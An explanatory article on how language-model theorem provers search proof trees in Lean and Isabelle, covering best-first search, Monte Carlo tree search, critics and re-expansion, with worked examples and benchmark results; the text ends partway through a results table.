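# Proof-tree search with parallel language-model queries in automated theorem proving

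## What does a language model do when it searches for a formal proof?

Automated theorem proving is the use of computers to find mathematical proofs. In its formal branch, the statement and the proof are both written in code precise enough for a program to check every step. Serious use of language models in this work began with GPT-f, a prover that OpenAI published in 2020. Many later provers work the same way. The model writes candidate steps, the checker accepts or rejects them, and a surrounding program decides what to try next.

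Proof-tree search is one way to make that decision. The program keeps the partial proofs that have passed the checker, asks the model to continue several of them, often at the same time, and returns to an earlier point when a continuation fails. Neural provers used tree search before GPT-f. Holophrasm, a system from 2016, used Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from game-playing programs. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) places Holophrasm among the earliest neural provers.

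### Proof assistants, tactics and proof states

A proof assistant is software that checks each step of a proof that a person or program has written as code. Most provers built on language models target Lean or Isabelle. Because the assistant checks every step, it does not matter where a proof came from, and a search can make good use of a model whose suggestions are mostly wrong.

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but the reader has to check that the statement has the intended meaning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives the example of a definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean compiles this definition, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³,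 so no proof of it would compile.

Most Lean proofs consist of tactics. A tactic is one command in a proof, and it changes what remains to be proved. Lean's official textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, has a theorem short enough to follow in full:

```lean
example (k : Nat) (f : Nat → Nat)
    (h₁ : f 0 = 0) (h₂ : k = 0) : f k = 0 := by
  rw [h₂]
  rw [h₁]
```

Here k is a natural number and f is a function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The theorem has two assumptions, f(0) = 0 (with the label h₁) and k = 0 (with the label h₂), and the claim is that f(k) = 0. The word `by` announces that tactics follow. Before the first of them, Lean displays this:

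```
k : Nat
f : Nat → Nat
h₁ : f 0 = 0
h₂ : k = 0
⊢ f k = 0
```

This is a proof state: the goals still open at a point in the proof, with the assumptions available for each. The symbol ⊢ marks the goal. The tactic `rw` (for "rewrite") takes an equation and replaces its left side with its right side. So `rw [h₂]` turns k into 0, the assumptions stay as they were, and the last line becomes:

```
⊢ f 0 = 0
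```

Then `rw [h₁]` turns f 0 into 0. That leaves the goal 0 = 0, and `rw` automatically closes any goal of the form t = t. No goals remain, so the theorem is proved.

The order of the tactics matters. If the proof opened with `rw [h₁]`, Lean would return an error and leave the state unchanged, because the goal f k = 0 does not contain f 0. The tactic `simp`, which simplifies a goal by rewriting it repeatedly, proves the same theorem in a single step if given both assumptions. Even for a theorem this small, a search has to distinguish tactics that fail from those that work, and longer proofs from shorter ones.

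### The policy

The policy is the language model that proposes the next tactic or the rest of the proof, which it does by text completion. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) describe the usual arrangement in their paper on *Thor*, a prover for Isabelle. The input is the proof state as text, perhaps with some context such as the most recent step, and the output is the next step. In their training data, a proof state averages 369 characters and a proof step 33, so in a typical query the model reads a short paragraph and writes half a line.

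Provers usually sample the model's answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns, rather than taking only the most probable one. Several queries about one state can therefore yield different tactics. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), an open-source prover for Lean, samples six tactics at a time and caps each at 24 tokens (words or fragments of words).

Choosing which library facts to cite is harder for a language model than writing a grammatical tactic. Many tactics have to cite a fact by name, and the libraries are large. The Archive of Formal Proofs, the main public collection for Isabelle, holds more than 200,000 theorems. Jiang and colleagues found that only 1.9% of the steps in which their model chose a library fact advanced the proof, compared with 28.2% of the steps that cited none.

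Provers differ in when they consult the proof assistant. A step-level prover generates and checks one tactic at a time, so the policy always reads the true current state. A whole-proof prover writes a complete proof before the proof assistant checks any of it. For the theorem above, a step-level policy would see the goal f 0 = 0 before writing the second line, while a whole-proof model would have to predict what the first line did and write `rw [h₁]` based on that prediction. Kripner and Straka call this a double burden, because the model has to choose the steps and also simulate the proof assistant.

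Whole-proof generation needs far fewer exchanges between the model and the proof assistant than step-by-step search, as Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, and any general-purpose language model can do it without special machinery. Some systems combine the two approaches. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 writes whole proofs but keeps the part before the first error and resumes from there, and many recent agents write a whole proof, read the error message and revise.

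### How a single line of attempts gets stuck

The simplest step-level prover samples one tactic at a time from the policy, without building a tree. It appends the tactic to the proof if the proof assistant accepts it, and samples again if not. This procedure can fail even when the policy can produce every tactic the proof needs.

A language model can keep proposing a tactic that has already failed. A rejected tactic leaves the proof state unchanged, so a policy whose only input is the state samples from the same probabilities again. If it gives 90% probability to one invalid tactic, eight independent samples will all be that tactic about 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). In a representative run of NanoProof, duplicates reduced the number of distinct tactics at 32% of the states, sometimes to a single one, and very short tactics were especially likely to be duplicated.

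Rejected tactics are common too. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) analyses 7.77 million tactic attempts on 241 theorems that its Isabelle prover failed to prove. Isabelle rejected 69.8% of them. The most frequent fault was citing a fact that the current context does not contain. That fault and well-formed tactics that do not fit the goal together account for 79% of the rejections. These figures cover only failed theorems, and the rejection rate on easier ones is presumably lower.

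In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a setup in which the model receives its previous whole proof with Lean's error message and writes a revision. In preliminary experiments, the model was still likely to repeat the same or similar failed proofs over several rounds. They don't report how often this happened, but they thought it serious enough to add a memory of past failures to the prompt.

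A prover can also return to an earlier goal using only valid tactics. The textbook chapter *Basics*, from *Mathematics in Lean*, proves a * b * c = b * (a * c) for real numbers, starting with `rw [mul_comm a b]`, which replaces a * b with b * a. If the next tactic is `rw [mul_comm b a]`, the original goal returns. Lean accepts both steps, so a prover that doesn't keep track of earlier goals could alternate between them until its budget ran out. NanoProof discards any tactic that leads to a goal already on the path from the theorem to the current state, and in a representative run this removed 18% of the tactics that Lean had accepted. The search doesn't need these tactics, because any proof that works from the second occurrence of a goal also works from the first.

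Besides repeating an earlier state exactly, a tactic can leave the prover with its old goals plus some new ones, or with the same goal and fewer assumptions. To avoid such steps, *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a prover for the proof assistant Coq that pruned every step whose result was at least as hard as a state already in the history. Neither this rule nor a check for exact repetition catches a prover that moves among goals that differ slightly each time. NanoProof found a proof of the identity x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) that is thirty tactics long, mostly rewrites that rearrange terms and signs, though three of the thirty suffice. Kripner and Straka could shorten 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic by deleting redundant steps.

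Whole-proof provers are hurt most by misreading the proof state early, because the mistake invalidates the steps that follow. Lean's textbook proves a + b + c = a + c + b with three rewrites. The first regroups the left side as a + (b + c). The second applies commutativity with b as an argument, so that it rewrites b + c and gives a + (c + b). The third regroups again. If the second rewrite lacks its argument, Lean still accepts the line, but it swaps the outer sum and produces (b + c) + a. The third rewrite then fails because no expression matches its pattern, so the error appears one line after the mistake. In a longer proof, every remaining line would assume a state that never occurred. Xin and colleagues call these compounding errors, and the survey *AI for Mathematics* likewise attributes the accumulation of errors in whole-proof generation to the lack of access to intermediate states.

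A step-level prover would receive the state with (b + c) + a and could continue from there. But it could still take a valid step that makes the proof impossible to finish. Lean's textbook warns about `generalize`, a tactic that replaces an expression with an arbitrary variable. Applied carelessly to the goal 2 + 3 = 5, it leaves 2 + x = 5 for arbitrary x, which is unprovable. Lean reports no error because it checks only that the new goal implies the old one, not whether the new goal is true. No later tactic can repair this, so the prover has to return to an earlier state.

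### The search tree

A search tree makes going back possible. Each node is a proof state, and each edge is a tactic that leads from one state to another. The root is the theorem with nothing done yet. A tactic that the assistant rejects adds no node, and a path that arrives at a state with no open goals is a proof, which the program reads off from the root downwards. In the tree for f k = 0, the proposal `rw [h₁]` leads nowhere, `rw [h₂]` leads to a node with the goal f 0 = 0, and `simp` with both assumptions leads straight to the end. If two paths arrive at the same state, the program can merge the nodes and spare itself the duplicate work. (Some tactics leave several goals that all need proofs, and for those a plain tree is not quite the right structure.)

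A search on such a tree repeats a loop until it finds a proof or exhausts its budget:

1. Select a node that looks worth continuing.
2. Expand it: ask the policy for one or more continuations.
3. Check the continuations in the proof assistant, discard the failures and add the rest to the tree.
4. Update the records that will guide the next selection.

Checking proofs is not trivial, because provers usually access Lean through an interface program that can start from any intermediate state. Kripner and Straka found that an earlier version of the interface they used skipped part of Lean's checking. On one benchmark, their search found 12 incorrect proofs that the interface accepted as valid. They repaired the interface, and they also export every finished proof as ordinary Lean code and recheck it from scratch.

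With a tree, a bad tactic wastes only the queries that went into it, and the other branches remain available. The failed runs in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* are consistent with this. Only 11 of the 451 failed runs never got past the initial state, and most got many steps deep before the budget ran out. The prover was not compared with an unbranched version, so it is unclear how much of that progress came from branching.

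The methods differ most in how they select the next state to expand. Best-first search always expands the state with the highest score. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) balances expanding branches with good past results against expanding those it has rarely tried. Its textbook form has four phases, which are selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation. In simulation, the program continues from the new node to some end point, and in backpropagation it passes the result up to every node on the path. Provers adapt the simulation phase. In DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the policy writes the whole remaining proof, which in effect serves as the simulation. NanoProof instead uses a critic, a learned model that scores how promising a proof state is, in this case by estimating how many steps remain.

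Proof search also differs from chess or Go in that a prover has no opponent and commits to nothing until it has a complete proof, whereas a game program has to commit to a move before its opponent replies. The prover therefore runs one long search per theorem and can return to any node at any time.

### Choosing a branch: UCB1

The standard rule for selection in MCTS is UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound". Starting at the root, the program computes a value for each branch at the current node, follows the branch with the highest value, and repeats this further down:

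$$\text{UCB1} = \frac{W}{N} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N_{\text{total}}}{N}}$$

N is the number of times the search has visited this branch, and W is the total reward from those visits, so W/N is the branch's average reward so far. N_total is the number of visits to all branches at this node, and ln is the natural logarithm. The square root is a bonus that shrinks as the branch gets more visits and grows slowly as the search visits other branches. Adding the bonus to the average gives a deliberately optimistic estimate of the branch's value. The formula would divide by zero for an unvisited branch, so the search usually tries each such branch once before applying the rule.

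Suppose a node has two branches, and the search has tried branch A eight times for a total reward of 4 and branch B twice for a total reward of 0. Each branch's score is its average reward plus an exploration bonus, so A scores 0.5 + 0.76 = 1.26 and B scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52. The search visits B next, despite its lower average reward. If that visit also earns no reward, B falls to 1.26 while A rises to 1.27, and the search returns to A. The search never permanently abandons a branch, but it visits a poor one less and less often.

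In theorem proving, the natural reward is 1 for a finished proof and 0 for anything else. As Xin and colleagues discuss, this gives the search no useful guidance until it finds a proof. Until then, every W is zero, so the first term is zero and the program chooses branches by the bonus alone, which spreads its visits evenly. To guide the search earlier, a prover needs another signal, such as a critic's estimate or a reward for reaching new states. PUCT, a widely used variant of the rule, weights the exploration term by the policy's probability for each tactic.

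### Benchmarks and pass@K

Nearly every paper reports results on miniF2F, a benchmark introduced in *MiniF2F* (2021). It contains 488 formalised school-competition problems, split evenly into test and validation sets. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the formal and ordinary-language versions disagree for more than half of the problems, and that some formal versions are simplified. They published a corrected edition.

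The PISA test set contains 3,000 Isabelle theorems that Jiang and colleagues drew at random from a held-out part of the Archive of Formal Proofs. The theorems are working results from mathematics and from software and hardware verification, not contest problems written to be hard. ProofNet has 185 validation and 186 test problems from textbooks in undergraduate subjects such as analysis, algebra and topology.

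The usual score is pass@K, the share of theorems that a system proves in at least one of K attempts. It rises with K even if the system stays the same. A prover with a 2% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt has a more than 90% chance of proving it within 128 attempts.

Papers also define an attempt differently. When Xin and colleagues sample whole proofs, they count each proof as one attempt. Kripner and Straka count an entire tree search of up to 512 rounds of the loop as one attempt, so their pass@16 allows up to 8,192 rounds per theorem. Xu and colleagues use the K in pass@K for the number of turns a model spends writing and revising one proof, so their pass@16 gives the model fifteen chances to correct it.

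## How does best-first search keep several partial proofs alive?

A best-first search keeps a queue of proof states it has reached but not yet expanded, ranked by score. When another branch scores higher than the current one, the search switches to it. The current branch's unexpanded states stay in the queue, and the search returns to them if their score becomes the highest again.

In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) built GPT-f around best-first search. Most step-level provers of the next few years adopted their version with small changes.

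### The algorithm of GPT-f

GPT-f writes proofs in Metamath, a proof language in which every step cites an axiom or an earlier theorem and gives the expressions that replace its variables. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, the prover can cite the transitivity of equality with 4 + 1 as the middle term, which leaves the goals 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. Because 4 + 1 does not occur in the original goal, it is hard to find by matching patterns. Polu and Sutskever hoped that a language model could generate such expressions as text.

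For each theorem, GPT-f runs this procedure:

1. Start a tree and a queue that contain only the theorem, with a score of 0.
2. Take the goal with the best score out of the queue.
3. Sample 32 steps for that goal from the policy.
4. Delete duplicates, check the remaining steps and discard the invalid ones.
5. Add the goals that the valid steps leave to the tree and to the queue, each with its score.
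6. Return to line 2, unless the tree now contains a complete proof or the search has made 128 expansions.

One search expands at most 128 goals and samples 32 steps for each, or 4,096 steps in total. All 32 samples for a goal start from the same input, so the hardware can generate them as one batch. In most of the experiments, Polu and Sutskever ran four searches per theorem, each from an empty tree. For the final test they ran 32 searches of 256 expansions each, and GPT-f proved 56.22% of about 1,000 held-out Metamath theorems, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system.

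The score of a goal is the sum of the log-probabilities of the steps that lead to it:

$$\text{score}(s_L) = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \log p(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here s_L is a goal reached after L steps, a_t is the step that the prover took at s_t, and p(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to that step. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the score ranks partial proofs by how likely the policy was to write exactly those steps in a row. (Polu and Sutskever describe the search as expanding the goal with the *lowest* total, which treats the same number as a cost with its sign reversed.)

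A log-probability is never positive, so a goal never scores higher than its parent in the tree. The search therefore expands goals in order of decreasing probability. This is Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm with −log p as the length of each edge.

Later provers for Isabelle and Lean usually put whole proof states in the queue instead of single goals. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes the Isabelle version, which otherwise scores entries, expands them and stops the search as GPT-f does.

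### A worked example

Suppose the policy proposes two valid tactics for a theorem, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.25. Their scores are ln 0.6 = −0.51 and ln 0.25 = −1.39, so the search expands the state after A. The best valid continuation there, A′, has probability 0.1, so its score is −0.51 − 2.30 = −2.81. B now has the highest score in the queue, and the search switches to it.

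If the best continuation of B, B′, has a probability of 0.2, the search then goes back:

| Expansion | State expanded | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the theorem | A (−0.51), B (−1.39) |
| 2 | A | B (−1.39), A′ (−2.81) |
| 3 | B | A′ (−2.81), B′ (−3.00) |
| 4 | A′ | B′ (−3.00) and any continuations of A′ |

The search would have expanded B′ before A′ only if B′ had a probability above 0.24, because 0.25 × 0.24 equals A′'s total probability of 0.06.

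In this example, the proof assistant reported no errors, and the search left A because its continuations were improbable. If the proof assistant had rejected every continuation of A, the expansion would have added nothing to the queue, and the search would still have moved to B next.

A state in the queue may never be expanded. Its score stays fixed while it waits, unlike a branch's value under UCB1. GPT-f's 128 expansions can produce up to 4,096 valid steps, so most of the states in its queue can still be unexpanded when the budget runs out.

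### LISA and Thor on the PISA theorems

PISA is a dataset and the software that lets a program send steps to Isabelle and read the resulting proof states. The dataset contains 2.49 million examples from Isabelle's core library and the Archive of Formal Proofs. The provers that researchers tested on it have their own names.

LISA (2021) applied GPT-f's approach to Isabelle with a 163-million-parameter model and proved 33.2% of the PISA test set. For Thor, Jiang and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter model, added the most recent proof step to its input and sampled with more randomness. This model alone proved 39.0%. Because all three things changed at once, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from model size.

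Their search works like GPT-f's but has tighter limits. The queue holds at most 32 states, so once it is full, the search discards a state for each one it adds. Each step can take up to 10 seconds in Isabelle. The search stops when it finds a proof, makes 300 queries to the model, runs for 500 seconds, or empties the queue.

Thor adds a way to hand steps to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that is much better than a language model at finding the library facts that a goal needs. Sledgehammer sends the goal and hundreds of possibly relevant facts to external automatic provers. If one of them succeeds, Sledgehammer uses the facts from that proof to rebuild it inside Isabelle, so Isabelle still checks everything.

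To teach the model when to call Sledgehammer, Jiang and colleagues ran it on the proof states in the training data and replaced the human author's step with a special marker wherever it succeeded. During a search, the program calls Sledgehammer whenever the model writes that marker. One theorem that only Thor proved is that the columns of a matrix up to number k + 1 are the columns up to number k together with one more. The model unfolded the definition and simplified the result, and Sledgehammer finished the proof.

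| System | Year | PISA test theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | 2021 | 33.2% |
| Sledgehammer alone, 120 seconds | 2022 | 25.7% |
| Language model alone | 2022 | 39.0% |
| Language model or Sledgehammer, each working alone | 2022 | 48.8% |
| Thor | 2022 | 57.0% |

The 8.2-point gap between the last two rows consists of theorems that needed both tools within one proof. For these theorems, the search has to reach a goal that Sledgehammer can close. Thor's advantage over the language model was largest on proofs that cite several facts and almost vanished on proofs that cite one or none.

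These results have since been surpassed. In *IsaMini*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported 69.1% in one attempt and 79.2% in eight, compared with a previous best of 71.0%. Their model writes a whole proof as an outline in a simplified language, without a search tree, and an improved Sledgehammer fills the gaps. Without the improved Sledgehammer, the one-attempt score was 35.5%. The comparison with Thor is approximate because they updated the test set to 2,962 theorems for a newer version of the archive. One of their two base models had probably seen PISA proofs in training, but the other, whose developers had removed those proofs from its training data, scored within about a point of it.

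### Why summed log-probability penalises long proofs

Every step adds a negative number to the sum, so a long line of good steps can rank below a single doubtful one. Seven steps with a probability of 0.8 each add up to 7 × ln 0.8 = −1.56. One step with a probability of 0.25 scores −1.39, so the search expands the single step first.

Polu and Sutskever noticed that this makes the search explore the tree breadth first. They also warned that sampling too many steps per goal might hurt performance for the same reason. Each extra sample near the root can add a shallow state that ranks ahead of deeper ones.

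Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, a step-level prover for Lean, divide the sum by a power of the path length:

$$\text{score}(s_L) = \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \log p(a_t \mid s_t)}{L^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. The score equals GPT-f's at α = 0 and the average log-probability per step at α = 1. With α = 0.5, the seven-step line scores −1.56 / √7 = −0.59, well ahead of the single step at −1.39. Any α above about 0.06 ranks the seven-step line first.

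Normalisation also lets a state outrank the state before it. If a step with probability 0.25 leads to a state where the next step has probability 0.9, the average rises from −1.39 to −0.75, and the search tends to continue down that line. A sharp drop still makes it switch branches. In the example with A and B, α = 1 gives A′ an average of −1.41 against −1.39 for B, so the search switches to B by a small margin.

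The penalty depends on the policy as well as on the formula. Xin, Xi and colleagues trained BFS-Prover by expert iteration, in which the prover repeatedly searches for proofs and learns from the ones it finds. They kept α at 0 throughout to avoid biasing the data. Even so, the average proof length rose from 10.2 tactics in one sampled round to 16.7 in a later one.

A more confident policy would explain part of this. If every step has a probability of 0.8, a proof of seventeen steps has a total probability of 0.02, and many short detours rank above it. At 0.95 per step, the total is 0.42, and few detours rank above it. Another part probably comes from the theorems, because each round removed the ones the prover had already proved and left harder ones.

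Training also reduced the number of wasted proposals. At each state on a successful path, Xin, Xi and colleagues paired the tactic that worked with one that Lean had rejected there, and trained the policy to prefer the one that worked. The resulting system, BFS-Prover, proved 72.95% of the miniF2F test set, counting problems solved in any run, the highest published score at the time. They concluded that best-first search can compete without a critic or MCTS. The result shows that a prover can be strong without either, but BFS-Prover also differed from its competitors in training data, so the comparison doesn't show how good its search rule is.

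### Replacing log-probability with a critic

A log-probability measures how likely the policy is to write a step, which is only indirect evidence that the resulting goal has a proof. The policy may give a high score to the careless use of `generalize` that turns 2 + 3 = 5 into the unprovable 2 + x = 5. A critic evaluates the state that a tactic produces, so it may rank the resulting goal low.

GPT-f already had a critic in its later experiments. Polu and Sutskever collected goals from earlier searches, labelled each by whether the search had proved it, and trained the same language model to predict the label. When a step leaves several goals, each gets the product of their predicted chances of being proved, because the step is useful only if all of them have proofs. The queue then ranks goals by this product instead of by summed log-probability. After two rounds of this training, the largest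 model trained this way proved 47.21% of the validation theorems, compared with 43.15% for a model trained on the new proofs without a critic. They report that the search became less breadth-first and followed the critic's confidence instead.

In *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a critic for Lean on comparisons between proof states. On a successful path, the critic should score a later state above an earlier one, so a path with five states gives up to ten comparisons. It should also score each state on the path above the states that other tactics produced from the same parent and that did not lead to a proof. Some of those states may well have had proofs that the search missed, so some of the comparisons are probably wrong.

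The two ways of ranking were compared on miniF2F with equal budgets of 256 passes per theorem, where each pass was a search of up to 600 expansions with 32 tactics per expansion. Best-first search on log-probability proved 59.4% of the test set. When half of the passes used the critic instead, the search proved 65.9%, or about sixteen more theorems. More passes on log-probability alone would hardly have closed the gap, since going from 64 to 256 passes had raised the score by only 0.2 points.

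The baseline ranked states by the average log-probability of their tactics, so it did not penalize length, and the critic's gain cannot come from removing such a penalty. The critic may judge states better, or the gain may come from using two rankings that find different proofs. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because no run used the critic in every pass. During the training searches, proofs averaged 1.66 lines with log-probability search and 4.44 lines with critic-guided search. Each average covers only the theorems that method proved, so part of the difference may arise because critic-guided search proved harder theorems.

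*HunyuanProver* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024), another step-level prover for Lean, uses a critic trained to estimate how many proof steps remain. The exact number is hard to predict for complicated states, so the critic narrows the range in stages. On a scale of 8, it would place a distance of 6 first in the upper half (5 to 8), then in the quarter containing 5 and 6, and finally at 6. The real scale goes up to 64. The search compares two states by their halves first and uses finer divisions only if the halves match, so it can still order the states correctly when the critic misses the exact number.

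The baseline ranked states by the policy's average log-probability per token. The distance critic raised the miniF2F score from 64.75% to 68.44% (nine more theorems out of 244) on the final version of the prover, and from 62.70% to 65.57% on an earlier version. With that earlier version, MCTS guided by a critic that predicts success proved two more theorems than best-first search with the distance critic, but those runs differ in both the search method and the critic.

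| System | Benchmark | Log-probability | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f (2020) | Metamath validation set | 43.15% | 47.21% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver (2024) | miniF2F test set | 59.4% | 65.9% (critic in half of the passes) |
| HunyuanProver (2024) | miniF2F test set | 64.75% | 68.44% |

The critic raised scores by about four to six and a half points in each case. The scores themselves are dated, because other provers had come close to 90% on miniF2F by 2025, as Xu, Wang and colleagues note.

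### Best-first search in 2026

*Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) still lists best-first search as the way many step-level provers guide their search, although the paper's own system works on whole proofs.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, compared best-first search with independent attempts, each of which follows a single line of tactics and stops when it fails. They used 458 Lean theorems whose known proofs have two to five steps. Every method had a budget of 256 expansions, but here one expansion means one sampled tactic and its check, so the whole budget equals eight of GPT-f's expansions. With ordinary training, best-first search proved 23.8% of the theorems and independent attempts proved 21.2%, a difference of twelve theorems.

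They then changed the training of the policy. Ordinary training tries to make every step of a known proof as probable as possible, as if the prover had only one chance at each. A search has many chances, so their new objective estimates how likely it is to find every step when it divides its budget evenly among them:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{L}\left[1-(1-p_t)^{N/L}\right]$$

With a budget of N = 256 tries and a proof of L = 4 steps, each step gets 64 tries. If the right tactic at step t has probability p_t = 0.05, it turns up at least once 96% of the time. If p_t = 0.01, it turns up 47% of the time. The training objective therefore gives the 5% tactic about 0.13 of its ordinary weight and the 1% tactic about 0.72, which concentrates training on the steps that a search would probably miss.

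After this training, best-first search proved 26.9% of the theorems, a gain of three points that is not statistically significant. A related objective that models best-first search more closely produced a clearer gain of 6.9 points on 407 theorems in a second experiment without time limits. Independent attempts also improved, to 26.6%, with an objective designed for them, which left best-first search only 0.3 points ahead on these short proofs.

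Ousherovitch and Tewari also calculate how exploring other branches reduces the effective number of expansions. Suppose that only the known proof, of L steps, counts as success, and that every tactic off its path uses κ expansions before the search returns. N expansions are then equivalent to only L + (N − L)/κ. For a proof of four steps and detours of eight expansions, 256 expansions are equivalent to about 35. A score that makes the search leave a bad branch early is therefore valuable, even if every branch stays in the queue.

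*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (Simon, Eble and Radons, October 2026) proposes a prover that keeps almost all of GPT-f's search. A model first writes a plan for the proof, and a best-first search in Lean then includes that plan in every query. The search makes up to 100 expansions of 32 tactics each within 600 seconds. As in GPT-f, a node's score is a sum with one term per step, but each term is the average log-probability of the tactic's tokens rather than the total. A tactic of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each would add −1.03 to the score in GPT-f but adds only −0.05 here, so citing a long name lowers the score only slightly. Each further step still lowers the score. When two paths reach the same state, the search keeps one node with the score of the path that arrived first. Simon and colleagues have not yet tested the design.

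It also expands each state only once, with a fixed number of tactics, a limitation of best-first search that Li and colleagues had pointed out in 2024. The 32 tactics come from beam search, a deterministic method of finding probable outputs, so querying the same state again would return the same list. If the right tactic is not on the list, the search has to find a proof through another state.

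## What stops a search from getting stuck on one failing step?

If a tactic turns out to be bad, the prover can continue from other branches of the search tree. The tree helps less when the language model fails to propose a tactic the proof needs, because most best-first provers expand each state only once.

Drawing more samples makes an expansion less likely to miss the tactic the proof needs. Suppose a theorem has only one proof, of five steps, and the policy gives the right tactic a probability of 0.2 at each step. With eight samples per state, each expansion includes the right tactic 83% of the time, so all five include it only 40% of the time. With 32 samples per state, all five include it more than 99% of the time.

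### The empty queue

A search that has missed a tactic usually continues for a while in branches that don't lead to a proof. Sometimes it stops early with an empty queue, meaning the proof assistant has rejected every proposed continuation and no states are left to expand. At a rejection rate of 70%, eight independent samples at one state all fail about 6% of the time. Duplicate samples make this more likely, and a narrow tree has few other states to try.

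In *DT-Solver*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) rebuilt GPT-f's method for Lean and allowed up to 300 seconds per theorem. But with eight samples per expansion, the average search on theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library, ended after 7.6 seconds. Successful searches averaged 15.1 seconds, so the failed ones must have averaged about 6.5. In one Isabelle example, best-first search stopped after 3.12 seconds without proving a theorem that has a two-step proof.

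Some provers also pass a failure up the tree. *HOList* (2019), an early environment for neural provers, marks a goal as unsuccessful when every tactic tried on it has failed. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) calls a goal invalid if its expansion produced no working tactic, or if every working tactic leads to at least one invalid goal. The label can spread this way from a leaf to the theorem itself. These rules save effort on hopeless goals, but they also give up on a provable goal when one batch of tactics happens to fail.

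### The virtual node

The remedy in DT-Solver is re-expansion, which means returning to a state already expanded to ask the policy for further tactics. DT-Solver runs a Monte Carlo tree search in which every state has one extra child, the virtual node. This node is imaginary and corresponds to no tactic. When the search selects it, the program samples another batch at the parent state, checks the tactics and adds any new states to the tree. (RMaxTS, the search in DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, reuses this device.)

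The virtual node competes with the real children for selection, so it needs a score of its own. For a real child, DT-Solver uses a form of PUCT:

$$\text{score}_{\text{child}} = \frac{W}{N} + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{N}$$

W, N and N_total have the same meaning as in UCB1, p is the policy's probability for the child's tactic, and the constant c sets the weight of exploration. The virtual node's score has the same two parts:

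$$\text{score}_{\text{virtual}} = \left(1 - \max \frac{W}{N}\right) + c\left(1 - \sum p\right)\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{n}$$

The maximum and the sum run over the n real children. The first part is large when even the best child looks poor. The second part contains the leftover policy probability, the share that the policy gave to tactics that have not yet produced a child. This share is large when the policy was not confident in any tactic that worked, and it shrinks as the state gains children.

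Suppose a state has two children, A and B, and c = 1. The search has visited A six times, with an average value of 0.5 and p = 0.3, and B three times, with an average value of 0.2 and p = 0.1. A scores 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 and B scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The virtual node scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 3/2 = 1.4, so the search queries the language model for more tactics. Suppose the new batch adds three children with a combined probability of 0.3, and the best of them has a value of 0.9 and p = 0.15. The virtual node's score drops to about 0.31, the best new child scores 1.42, and the search visits that child next.

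The queue can't become empty because every state keeps its virtual node. The search ends only when it finds a proof, reaches 300 seconds or makes 128 expansions.

Re-expansion doesn't always get a search unstuck when the policy keeps proposing the same invalid tactic. A rejected tactic never becomes a child, so its probability remains part of the leftover probability. If the policy gives that tactic a 90% probability, three batches of eight samples will contain only that tactic 8% of the time. Re-expansion also needs random sampling, so it would not work with beam search.

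### A critic that reads the path

The values in W come from a critic. Wang, Yuan and colleagues noticed that states along a correct proof tend to resemble one another more than states on a wrong path do, so they gave the critic some of the path as well as the current state. They trained it on paths from searches on the training theorems, each labelled 1 if it led to a proof and 0 if it did not.

The critic was tried with four inputs: the current state alone, the theorem with the current state, the previous state with the current one, and the entire path with its tactics. On held-out paths, the critic given the entire path classified 70.7% correctly, and the one given only the current state classified 66.4%. An older design, a GPT model trained to predict the outcome, classified 63.6% correctly.

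Better classification hardly improved the search. On Mathlib with eight samples per expansion, the search proved 48.4% of the theorems with the full-path critic and 47.9% with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of a critic. The best of the four critics was given only the previous and current states, and the search proved 49.6% with it.

Length was part of the trouble, because the critic could read at most 512 tokens and the full path exceeded that in 53% of the queries. In those cases the program cut off the beginning of the path, including the theorem. On a subset of theorems with short proofs, where nothing needed cutting, the full-path critic scored 93.2% and the critic that read the theorem and the current state scored 90.7%. Wang, Yuan and colleagues offer a second explanation, that finding the right state helps little when the policy can't produce the right tactic there.

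### What re-expansion gained

Wang, Yuan and colleagues rebuilt the earlier provers they compared with, because none had released its code. They then kept the same policy but replaced best-first search with their own search and critic. As a control, they ran their search without virtual nodes, so that it could expand each state only once. They tested on 600 theorems from PISA in Isabelle and 1,580 from Mathlib in Lean.

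| Search | 8 samples per expansion | Average time | 32 samples per expansion | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PISA, LISA's policy** | | | | |
| Best-first | 16.8% | 59 s | 27.3% | 229 s |
| MCTS without re-expansion | 13.3% | 38 s | 21.1% | 209 s |
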